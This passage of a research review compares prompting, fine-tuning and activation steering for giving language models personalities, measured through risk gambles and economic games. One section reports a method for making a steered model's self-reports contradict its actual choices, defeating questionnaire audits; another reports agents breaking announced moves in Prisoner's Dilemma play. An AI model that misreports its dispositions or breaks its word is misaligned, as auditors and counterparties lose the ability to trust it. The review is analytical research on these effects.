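In their abstract, Handa and colleagues describe prompting as causing almost no loss of ability, fine-tuning as strong but damaging to ability, and steering as competitive. Their results support the claim about prompting, but fine-tuning did no more damage than prompting on MMLU. Both lowered Gemma's score by seven points, and on Llama 3 8B fine-tuning lowered it by about one point and prompting by about two. Steering produced the smallest change in personality and by far the largest loss on MMLU. Each method had its own baseline run, so small differences between methods mean little, but steering's 19-point gap is large.

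Feng and colleagues found a much smaller gap between steering and fine-tuning. Steering with their trait vectors scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61 on a benchmark that rates how well answers express the intended personality. The benchmark can't detect a loss of knowledge like the one in Gemma. Lambert, reviewing work on how companies give chatbots their character, reports that fine-tuning outperforms steering and is more robust than prompting.

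Steering can have side effects besides lost accuracy. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, describes an evaluation in which steering towards joy made a model less careful about privacy and steering towards anger made its text more toxic. A trait rating wouldn't have revealed either effect.

A prompt and a vector can be used on the same model at once, and their effects can conflict. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode Big Five vectors, so an operator who steers an assistant towards patience may lose the effect as soon as a user asks it to be short-tempered. When the prompt and vector encourage the same behaviour, combining them can have a stronger effect than using either alone. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions, Gemma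 2 9B followed 85.7% of them with a prompt alone and 93.1% with a prompt and their variable-strength vector. A vector that looks weak in tests without a persona prompt might therefore have a much larger effect in a product that already has one.

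## Checking whether choices under risk change

An assistant that gives financial advice, or an agent that spends money for someone, often has to choose between a safe outcome and an uncertain one. A persona that shifts those choices could cost people money, and a questionnaire may not reveal the shift. Economists and psychologists have studied such choices in people for decades and have established methods for quantifying them.

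### Measuring an attitude to risk

Economists describe a gamble by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, which is the average payoff over many plays. A risk-neutral decision-maker considers only expected value. A risk-averse one accepts a lower expected value in exchange for certainty, while a risk-seeking one accepts it for the chance of a large win.

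Suppose the choice is between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $110, otherwise nothing. A simple model of risk attitude values x dollars at x^a. If a = 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 110 = 55, more than the sure 50. If a = 0.8, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 110^0.8 = 21.5, less than the sure sum's 50^0.8 = 22.9. A lower a reduces the value of large payoffs by a larger proportion than that of small ones, which makes the gamble less attractive.

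A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. With a = 0.8, the certainty equivalent of this gamble is $46.25, because 46.25^0.8 is also 21.5. A researcher who learns that someone would swap the gamble for $46.25, but for nothing less, can therefore work backwards to find that a = 0.8.

Cumulative prospect theory (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1992) extends this to losses and to how people misjudge probabilities. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues fitted it to language models in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025). In their version, a gain of x is worth x^α and a loss of x is worth −λx^β. A probability p is weighted as w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). To value a gamble, they multiply each outcome's worth by its weighted probability and add the results.

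| Parameter | What it measures | Median for people |
|---|---|---|
| α | value of gains; below 1 means risk-averse over gains | 0.88 |
| β | value of losses; below 1 means risk-seeking over losses | 0.88 |
| λ | loss aversion; above 1 means losses outweigh equal gains | 2.25 |
| γ for gains | below 1 inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones | 0.61 |
| γ for losses | the same for losses | 0.69 |

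When γ is 0.61, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 50% chance as about 42%. The theory uses this to explain why some people buy lottery tickets and also turn down a favourable coin toss. If all five parameters equal 1, the formula reduces to expected value.

Psychologists also use games in which the player decides how much risk to take. In the Columbia Card Task, the player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many of them are loss cards. Each gain card turned over adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a virtual balloon adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player then loses the money from that balloon. Researchers measure risk-taking by the number of cards turned over or pumps made. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior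 Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, gave both games to language models, which had to state in advance how many cards they would turn over or how many pumps they would make.

These games are imperfect measures even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large 2017 study in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with each other and with the questionnaires. So a model whose answers and choices disagree is not unusual by human standards, but the disagreement still matters to anyone who wants to predict its choices from its answers.

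### Big Five prompts and the price of a gamble

Hartley and colleagues tested seven commercial models from 2024. They described a gamble and asked for the smallest sure sum the model would accept instead. If the gamble lost money on average, they asked for the most the model would pay to avoid it. They did this for 56 gambles, 15 times per setting, and searched for the parameters that best fitted the answers. An earlier method had offered lists of sure sums to accept or reject, but models with a persona tended to accept or reject the whole list.

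Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash had parameters close to 1, so Hartley and colleagues call them risk-neutral rational agents. The smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were less consistent, with loss aversion of 0.74 and 1.19, both far below the human 2.25. "Rational agent" may be too strong a label, because the prompt told the models to think step by step, and a model that calculates and reports the expected value will look risk-neutral regardless of how it would behave when it had to choose.

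The personas were built with the adjective method of Serapio-García and colleagues, with openness set to levels 1, 3, 7 and 9 (GPT-4 Turbo also had level 5). People higher in openness tend to take more risk over gains and less over losses, so both correlations below would be positive if the models behaved the same way. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Model | Openness level and α (gains) | Openness level and β (losses) |
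|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52* | 0.44* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41* | 0.46* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33* | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51* | −0.32* |

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o followed the human pattern, while both Gemini models went against it. Claude 3 Sonnet was risk-averse over gains at low openness and risk-seeking at high openness. GPT-4o became less risk-averse as openness increased, but it was not risk-seeking over gains at any level.

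Openness was also the only trait with a significant effect on GPT-4o's α or β. In people, the other four traits are related to risk-taking too, with extraverts taking more risks and agreeable, conscientious and neurotic people taking fewer. Agreeableness was significantly correlated with GPT-4o's loss aversion, λ (−0.44), but this probably means little. Hartley and colleagues fitted the openness correlations on gambles that offered only gains or only losses, and the agreeableness correlation appears to come from the same kind of fit. λ cancels out of the formula for such gambles, so they can't measure loss aversion.

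Hartley and colleagues suggest that smaller models lose human-like biases when developers train them to imitate larger ones. That fits the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger of its pair, also moved in the wrong direction. Another possible explanation is that the low-openness adjectives include "unintelligent", which could make a model misprice gambles for reasons unrelated to risk. The study didn't test an irrelevant persona, so it can't show how much any change of character would have moved the prices.

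### Nine ways to build a risk vector

Han and colleagues' Personality Illusion study (2025) tested choices rather than stated prices. According to Kocielnik and colleagues' summary, persona prompts changed how models described their self-regulation but not how much risk they took in the Columbia Card Task.

The mismatch could be an artefact, since a questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts and may put a model in very different internal states. To address this, Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Han's, added the same vector at the same strength in both tasks. They ran the questionnaires and games in separate conversations so that answers to one couldn't influence the other.

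The researchers used four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. They used two questionnaires. The first was the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which never mentions risk. They scored the answers for the profile typical of human risk-takers, who are high in openness and extraversion and low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the second, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as gambling.

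The nine methods of building a vector fall into four families:

- **Task instructions.** One method contrasts orders to play the game boldly or cautiously. The other contrasts statements of intent to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy.
- **Own choices.** Both methods use no description at all. They sort versions of the game by how far the model would go in each, then contrast its activations on the two halves. One method subtracts averages and the other trains a classifier.
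- **Risk dispositions.** These methods describe a risk-taker and a cautious person without mentioning the game. One covers areas of life such as investing and sport, another covers thrill-seeking, and the last follows Chen and colleagues' persona vector pipeline.
- **Big Five profiles.** One method describes the risk-taker's personality profile without mentioning risk. The other adds up five separate trait vectors.

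Kocielnik and colleagues scored the card task by comparing the probability that the model would turn over more than 16 cards with the probability that it would turn over 16 or fewer. They steered the model towards risk and then away from it, and took the difference between the two scores. They repeated each test under 20 conditions, some of which gave the model an irrelevant role such as makeup artist.

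Each model also had eight random directions as a control. An effect counted only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of those directions, on the intended side. The table gives median effects in the same standard deviation units.

| Family | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
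| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of trait description (the last two rows) passed the control in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Random directions can be a lenient control, which makes the result for games more convincing.

By contrast, the vectors built from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behavioural combinations but barely moved the questionnaires. The passes are less impressive because the researchers built these vectors from the same quantity that the test measures. A model presumably turns over more cards in games with few loss cards or large gains, so the vectors may partly encode how favourable a game looks. They also kept only 7% of their effect on the game they weren't built from, so they probably don't represent a general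 appetite for risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues raised the steering strength of the trait vectors to as much as eight times the standard setting, but the average effect on choices stayed within the control range at every strength. A few individual combinations of model, vector and task did shift, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. For example, Qwen turned over fewer cards under vectors meant to make it bolder. Most of the shifts towards risk came from the balloon task, whose scores are less trustworthy because the models gave only about 4% of their probability to a usable answer.

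The same trait descriptions had more effect as prompts. At the standard strength, a prompt moved the model a median of about 11 times as far as the vector built from the same text, across all the texts tested, including task instructions. Prompted trait descriptions shifted choices under risk slightly in the intended direction in every model, typically by less than a fifth as much as they shifted questionnaire answers. The zero out of 40 therefore applies to trait vectors, not to trait prompts.

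### The wording shortcut

Task instructions seemed to be the exception because they changed both outputs, passing the control in 11 of 16 behavioural combinations and 24 of 32 questionnaire combinations. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible is also an instruction to give a large number, so a vector built from it might push the model towards large numbers without affecting its attitude to risk.

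To check this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more vectors for surface features. One came from contrasting always choosing a large number with always choosing a small one, and another from sentences about counting 47 books or 2 books. Others captured the game's vocabulary, the layout of a questionnaire, and agreement with its statements.

They then removed from each steering vector the part that lay along these twelve directions. For example, in two dimensions, if the steering vector is (2, −1) and the "large number" direction is (1, 0), removing the overlap leaves (0, −1). If the model responds to (0, −1) much as it did to (2, −1), the wording cue wasn't responsible for the response.

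Vectors from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices, and the remaining effect never exceeded the control at any strength. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. In all four models, the vector for playing boldly was more similar to a vector for "turn over many cards" than to the vector for the other risk instruction.

Whether this counts as a shortcut depends partly on how the term is defined. In these games, giving a large number is the risky choice, so removing the number cue may also remove some of the real policy, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. A version of the card task that asked how many cards to leave face down would separate a preference for large numbers from a preference for risk, because the risky answer would then be a small number.

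### Driving reported and enacted risk apart

The vectors that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed questionnaire answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed what the first group shared with the families that changed questionnaire answers, 92% to 97% of the effect on choices remained. Trait descriptions, by contrast, overlapped heavily in their effects on questionnaire answers. When the researchers removed what the risk dispositions shared with the other families that changed those answers, only 7% of the risk dispositions' effect on the answers remained.

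Because the two kinds of vector overlapped so little, the researchers could apply one of each to a model at the same time. When both vectors pointed towards risk or both away from it, choices and self-descriptions moved together in 91% of tests. When the researchers reversed the questionnaire vector, choices and self-descriptions moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of tests (69% to 89% across the four models), up from 8.5% before the reversal. A steered model could thus describe itself as more cautious while choosing more risk, or as bolder while choosing less.

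In Qwen, shifting choices and questionnaire answers in opposite directions was as easy as shifting them in the same direction, but in Ministral, attempts at opposite shifts succeeded 29 percentage points less often. Opposite shifts were harder to produce when the choice vector also moved the questionnaire answers the same way as the choices. Putting more weight on the questionnaire vector made opposite shifts more common but weakened the effect on choices.

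These rates count the direction of each shift, so they don't show that a model became reckless. The method also requires access to a model's activations, and the choice vectors work on only one game. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone auditing a modified model with a questionnaire. Someone with access to the activations can make the model's answers misleading, and ordinary trait steering can unintentionally make its answers inconsistent with its choices.

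### Vectors from choices between gambles

An earlier paper, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), found that a vector built from a model's choices could affect much more than one game. The researchers had Google's Gemma 2 9B repeatedly choose between two gambles with payoffs of $0, $50 and $100. Each round paired the gamble it had just chosen with a new random one, and the prompt included no record of earlier rounds. Across 3,000 choices, the model kept the gambles it favoured more often, which gave a map of its preferences. The researchers used a regression to predict a gamble's place on that map from the model's activations, and took the regression weights as the steering vector.

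They tested it on four classic gambles, such as a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding the vector made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A second vector, built from the model's certainty equivalents, also shifted its choices. A third, built from pairs of words such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect. This is consistent with Kocielnik and colleagues' conclusion that a vector built from words about risk is a poor way to change risky decisions.

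The studies differ on how far the effect spreads. Zhu and colleagues also had Gemma rate 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The vector derived from choices shifted these ratings too. When they steered the model's writing towards risk, it more often described offences as "slightly" wrong.

The results don't clearly show that the effect spreads from one test to another. Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer for each test using that test's own results. For the main vector, this was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, so they didn't show that one intervention changes both. Rating the danger of bungee jumping is also different from saying whether one would do it. Finally, the study compared its vectors with each other rather than with random directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift another disturbance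 of equal size would have caused.

### Personalities trained into the weights

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained a Thinking variant and a Feeling variant of each of four small Llama and Qwen models, based on the Myers-Briggs scheme, and tested them with a benchmark called SPACE. The training data had 12,159 pairs of responses, one in each style, and training adjusted each variant's weights to favour its style. The variants scored about as well as the original models on three standard benchmarks.

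In one task, each model chose between two slot machines after seeing one past result from machine A and three from machine B, so A was the less familiar option. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose A in 74.3% of cases, the Thinking variant in 84.2% and the Feeling variant in 31.3%.

Liu and colleagues then prompted the Feeling variant to decide by logic and consistency. Its share of A choices rose to 66.3%, still below the original model's. With the same prompt, the original model chose A 78.6% of the time. The prompt therefore undid only about four fifths of the shift caused by training, which suggests that a system prompt can't be relied on to cancel a personality trained into the weights.

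Prompting also changed questionnaire answers more than training did, but it changed choices on the machines much less. A Feeling prompt raised the original model's share of feeling answers from 63.0% to 93.5%, while training raised it to 82.6%. On the machines, the same prompt lowered the share of A choices by 11 points and training lowered it by 43, so the questionnaire results were a poor guide to which intervention had the larger effect on this task.

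Results differed on a set of 1,764 lottery choices. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the option with more variable payoffs 54.5% of the time, and the Feeling variant did so 69.7% of the time. The Thinking prompt lowered the Feeling variant's rate to 24.4%, which Liu and colleagues count as a reversal. But on the original model, the Thinking and Feeling prompts each lowered the rate to about 23%. Since these opposite prompts had about the same effect, the drop probably comes from adding a personality instruction of any kind.

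Liu and colleagues report that, across all of SPACE's tasks, trained shifts kept their direction under an opposing prompt in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. This figure includes comparisons with no shift at the start or none left at the end, which make up roughly a quarter of those counted as kept. For lottery choices alone, the shift reversed in five of eight comparisons.

The published answer counts also suggest that the shifts in risk may come from a trained habit of answering with one letter. Llama 3.2 3B's Feeling variant answered "B" to 91.5% of the lotteries, up from 58.4% for the original model. It also moved towards B in the machine task, where B was the familiar machine. The Thinking variant moved towards A in both tasks, and the two Qwen models show the same pattern with smaller shifts. Unless the researchers swapped the labels, this habit could produce much of the Feeling variant's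 apparent preference for variable payoffs and aversion to unfamiliar machines.

That explanation can't account for every result in SPACE. In a film recommendation task that had no A or B options, Llama 3.2 3B's Feeling variant asked for more information in 74.8% of conversations, and its Thinking variant did so in 5.9%. The training clearly changed some decisions, but it is much less certain that it changed the models' attitude to risk.

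### Why the results differ

The main conflict between the two studies must come mostly from the method or the task. Model size can't explain it, because both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the standard strength, trait vectors changed neither model's choices more than the control did. Training changed Llama's lottery choices a lot (the Thinking variant chose the risky option 47.2% of the time and the Feeling variant 69.8%) but barely changed Qwen's (76.4% and 75.5%).

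The difference in method is a plausible cause. Training changes weights throughout the network and learns from thousands of complete responses, while a vector shifts the model's activations in the same way at every token. Training may also tie choices to self-description more closely. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning models on risky choices led them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Their own choice vectors mostly did not have this effect.

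The tasks could explain some of the conflict too. Models answer with a number in the card and balloon games, a letter in SPACE's lotteries and a price in Hartley and colleagues' study. An intervention can shift any of these answers for reasons unrelated to risk, such as making the model name larger numbers, prefer B or make arithmetic mistakes. A persona test needs to swap the order of the options and include questions where the risky answer is the smaller number. It should also include an irrelevant persona, since the lottery results show how much a prompt can change choices regardless of the trait it describes.

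Size may still affect how strongly a model responds. On SPACE's machine task, the gap between Thinking and Feeling variants was larger in the smaller model of each family. It was 53 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 34 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 18 for Qwen2.5 3B and 7 for Qwen2.5 7B. On lotteries, the larger Llama had the slightly larger gap. In Hartley and colleagues' tests, the two models with human-like patterns were larger members of their families, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, also a larger member of its family, did not show those patterns. Family seems to matter at least as much as size, though every model in these studies is either small or from 2024.

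The studies also differ in how much the models could reason before answering. Hartley and colleagues asked for reasons first, while Kocielnik and colleagues measured the probabilities of an immediate answer. A trait might influence a decision mainly through the considerations a model writes down before deciding, such as how bad a loss would be, and an immediate answer doesn't include these. The card and balloon results could therefore understate a trait vector's effect on an agent that reasons at length before acting.

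## Checking whether cooperation and promise-keeping change

When an assistant bargains over a price or shares a server with other companies' agents, its choices harm or benefit someone else, whereas a gamble mostly affects the player who takes it. What the assistant announces beforehand can also change what the other side does. Economists study such choices with small games that have exact payoffs.

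### The games

In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum, such as $100, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, so the amount given is a fairly direct measure of generosity.

In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the proposed split, leaving both players with nothing. A large offer may therefore come from kindness or from fear of rejection. The second player's decision shows how much unfairness they will tolerate.

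In the Trust Game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends $100, the second receives $300, so both can gain, but the first loses the $100 if the second returns nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) used the following payoffs, which are years in prison, so lower numbers are better.

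| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 5, B: 0 |
| A defects | A: 0, B: 5 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A serves less time by defecting, whether B cooperates (0 years instead of 1) or defects (3 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so two self-interested players both defect and serve 3 years each, even though they would serve only 1 year each if both cooperated. In a one-shot game, nobody can punish a defection. In the repeated game, players see each other's earlier moves, and a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later, so researchers can also use it to measure retaliation and forgiveness.

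### Steering towards altruism

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5 7B with a pipeline much like that of Chen and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. The opposing prompts were five instructions to put others first and five to put oneself first. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang took the vector from layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers.

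The model then played six games as the first player, giving a decision and a short justification each time. In the Dictator Game, it gave away $15 of its $100 on average without steering, and as much as $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. With steering, it also offered more in the Ultimatum Game, cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and paid more in an "Apology Game", where it decides how much to give a player after causing that player to lose $100.

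This is a clear change in behaviour, whereas the trait vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues tested left risk-taking unchanged. The difference is probably because the altruism instructions come close to describing the tested action. One of them asks for advice in favour of generous and self-sacrificing behaviour, which is nearly an instruction to give money away, but a description of a curious, outgoing person doesn't indicate how many cards to turn over.

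A tendency to pick larger numbers could also have raised the dollar amounts, since the generous answer in all three money games is the larger one. It can't explain the rise in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model picks one of two words. A sixth game, in which players decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, would have been a good check because restraint there means a smaller number, but Sun and Zhang didn't analyse the amounts in that game. They also report no random-direction control.

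Steering away from altruism had a much smaller effect. The model became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but below that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the exact opposite of altruism. As support, they note that telling the model to be selfish moved its activations along the vector hardly more than giving it no instruction.

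Random errors could also explain this result. The unsteered model gave only $15, so negative steering could not reduce giving by much, and strong steering in either direction made the answers less coherent. When most gifts are already close to zero, random errors tend to raise the average.

The justifications changed more consistently than the amounts. The table shows how often three words appeared per response, on average, at each steering coefficient.

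| Word | −3 | 0 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" (Dictator Game) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "payoff" (Apology Game) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

With steering at −3, the model mentioned utility more than seven times as often as without steering, but its gifts were larger than at −2. Someone who read only the justifications would think the model had kept getting more selfish.

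### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness in the same way, and it produced a much larger gap between the model's words and its choices. They tested it in eight scenarios, most of which gave the model a reason to hold a grudge, such as a Trust Game partner who had returned nothing last time. Positive steering raised GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how forgiving the model's words were in every game, but it made the model's choices less forgiving in the Trust Game, a partner-choice game and a punishment game.

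The Trust Game responses suggest how this happened. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending only about $30 as a cautious first sign of trust. The unsteered model more often sympathised with the partner's difficulties and pointed out how much it could gain by investing. The instructions used to create the vector mention second chances after a betrayal, so the vector may lead the model to write about the betrayal itself, which gives it reasons to be cautious.

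Someone can forgive a partner and still not want to hand them $100, so sending less money isn't always unforgiving. In the partner-choice game, one candidate had returned a fair share in only two of ten earlier games, so avoiding that candidate is sensible. The punishment game tests forgiveness more directly. The other player has taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Paying to hurt someone is hard to describe as forgiveness, but here too the choices moved in the opposite direction from what more forgiveness would predict.

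The altruism vector had a milder version of the same problem. In the Apology Game, altruism ratings tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, while the amount paid rose by only half. If the researchers had relied on the judge model alone, they would have overestimated the altruism vector's effect and got the direction of the forgiveness vector's effect wrong in several games.

A player's choices also depend on what they expect from others. Someone might send money in the Trust Game out of generosity or because they expect a good return. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors from instructions to expect altruism or forgiveness from other people, then rewrote the games so that the model had to predict the other player's move. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did. Sun and Zhang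 conclude that the model represents its own behaviour partly separately from that of other players.

That conclusion needs a second test. A vector built from text about others' behavior has an obvious advantage when the task is to predict that behavior. If expectations about others are separate from the model's own giving, the expectation vectors should also have little effect on how much it gives, but the published comparison covers only predictions.

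### Agreeable players and exploitation

Ong and colleagues steered Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion weights, using a vector for each Big Five trait. The model reasoned in writing before each move and played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against simple programs, including one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that moved at random. The agreeableness vector had the largest effect. These are median rates:

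| Behaviour | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a player who always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperating when a random player returns to cooperation after defecting | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defecting after a random player defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Vectors for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness each brought the median rate of unprovoked defection, against the player who always cooperated, down to zero.

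Under the payoff table, each cooperative move against a constant defector adds two years to the model's sentence. At the first row's cooperation rate of 0.44, the agreeable model would serve about 39 years over ten rounds, while a model that always defected would serve 30.

The agreeable model seems to have cooperated more in general, without much regard to the other player's last move. Against the random player, it cooperated about three quarters of the time whether that player had just defected or had just gone back to cooperating. Ong and colleagues call the second row forgiveness, but that name is doubtful given the third row. The model cooperated less with the constant defector, so a long record of defection still made some difference.

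When two agreeable models played each other, they served 60% fewer years in total than the unsteered pair. If the unsteered pair defected in every round, perfect cooperation would reduce the total by about 67%, so the agreeable pair probably achieved most of the possible reduction. Across pairings, agreeable and conscientious models produced the best joint results but the worst results for themselves. A company that steers its agent towards agreeableness therefore helps whoever that agent meets, but whether the company benefits depends on how the other agents behave.

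### Announced and actual moves

Ong and colleagues also ran a version in which the players announced "cooperate" or "defect" before choosing. Without steering, Mistral-Nemo's move differed from its announcement at a median rate of 70%. With the agreeableness vector, the rate fell to 0% against a considerate opponent and 10% against an exploitative one. With the conscientiousness vector, it fell to 10% and 20%, respectively.

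These figures don't separate honesty from cooperation. A player who always announces cooperation and then cooperates keeps every promise, so the drop in broken promises may only reflect the rise in cooperation. A better test of honesty would count how often the model announced a defection before defecting.

Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, ran a similar test with Myers-Briggs prompts. Two GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player chooses between fighting over a resource and backing down. In each round, each agent sent one message, and then both chose their moves. The agents were told that they didn't have to do what they had announced.

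Agents prompted with a Thinking type defected in about 90% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with about 50% for those with a Feeling type. Thinking types also changed their move less often within a game, with an average switch rate of 0.07 compared with 0.16. The researchers see the lower switch rate as a sign of steady planning, but it may follow from the high defection rate, since an agent that nearly always defects rarely switches.

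The honesty rate is the share of rounds in which an agent made the move it had announced. It averaged about 54% for introverted types and 33% for extraverted ones, and Judging types were somewhat more honest than Perceiving types. Besta and colleagues explain that people describe introverts as cautious and self-controlled, and Judging types as rule-following.

The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. If an agent always announces cooperation, its honesty rate equals its cooperation rate, so introverted agents may have scored higher because they cooperated more or because they admitted to planned defections. The researchers recommend introverted profiles for negotiation and healthcare, but an agent that breaks its word in 46% of rounds is poorly suited to either, since people must be able to rely on what it tells them.

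Introverted agents also wrote longer justifications and responded more slowly, which Besta and colleagues interpret as deeper reflection. But a model takes longer to write more text, so the two measures largely capture the same thing, and a longer justification isn't necessarily better. The researchers separately report that agents cooperated more when they wrote private notes before talking to each other. An operator can add that step without giving the agents a personality.

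Most of the prompted personality types clearly passed a 60-item online personality test used to check the prompts. But the test prompt included four example answers that matched the intended type, so a pass is weak evidence that the personality prompt worked by itself.

The gap between Thinking and Feeling types also appears in a much smaller model. In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), Llama 3.2 3B played 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in every pairing of the sixteen types. Feeling types cooperated in 76% of rounds and Thinking types in 22%. As with the agreeable models, the more cooperative types scored lower, with Feeling types earning 41.2 points per game and Thinking types 45.5. Two players who always cooperated would have earned 60 each. Introverts cooperated slightly more than extraverts, 52% against 46%.

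Qiu chose this model after trying several, because some exaggerated the personality stereotypes and others understated them. The gap may go in the same direction in other models, but its size evidently depends on the model.

The personalities of a few agents can also affect a whole group. Qiu placed 50 agents in a network where a handful had far more connections than the rest. Changing the personalities of the best-connected 10% of agents raised the cooperation rate from 28% to 67%.

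### Departures from human behaviour

A persona can strongly change a model's choices without making it behave like people who have the trait. Zakazov and colleagues tested this in two settings where psychologists had human data. In the first, seven models played the second player in an Ultimatum Game over $10, with agreeableness or openness set to each of nine levels. People higher in either trait tend to accept unfair offers more often.

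More agreeable personas accepted more often, but more open personas accepted less often in all seven models. The openness result held under five wordings of the prompt on GPT-4o mini. In every model except GPT-4, raising a trait by one level sometimes moved the acceptance rate against the overall trend.

The second setting was based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered participants, acting as teachers, to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. A 2015 study found that more agreeable and more conscientious people gave stronger shocks, perhaps because they were more willing to go along with the person in charge. Zakazov and colleagues had three models continue a story about such a teacher, 50 times for each persona, and recorded the average shock level at which the teacher withdrew.

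| Model | No persona | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

The agreeable teachers stopped earlier in every model, the opposite of the human result. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. The agreeable teachers often apologised to the learner and worried about their wellbeing, so the researchers think the prompt mostly set how good or evil the character was. This is plausible because the low-agreeableness prompts included the word "immoral".

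Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A researcher who uses personas to simulate human participants would get the wrong answer, but a company would presumably be glad that its agreeable assistant doesn't obey an order to hurt someone. The human data used for comparison are also limited to one doctoral thesis for the Ultimatum Game and one study for Milgram's experiment. The models wrote about a character called "The Teacher", so the results may not apply to an assistant that receives such an order itself.

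The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less willing to continue the shocks than the May version and much more sensitive to the "most agreeable" prompt. An operator would therefore need to retest a persona's behaviour after the provider updates the model.

### When a matching vector isn't the cause

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed how much a model gives by training it, then checked whether persona vectors could account for the change. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 32B on invented articles about why people use AI assistants. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set of articles and to exploit others in another.

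In Trust Games with $10, the copy trained on exploitative users generally sent less to people than the copy trained on helpful users. The difference depended on whether a person or a random device decided how much to return. After seeing ten exchanges in which the partner returned little, the exploitative-user copy sent $0.08 when a person made the decision and $7.19 when a random device with the same record did, so the training hadn't simply made the model reluctant to send money.

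Self-reports predicted behavior poorly here too. On a questionnaire about trust in people, the exploitative-user copy scored 1.7 out of 5 and the original model scored 4.0, yet the copy sent an unfamiliar person more money on average ($3.47 versus $1.54). Expected returns didn't fully explain how much the copies sent either. When an AI user had a record of ten fair exchanges, both trained copies predicted a return of about $15, but the exploitative-user copy sent $3.7 and the helpful-user copy sent about $8.6.

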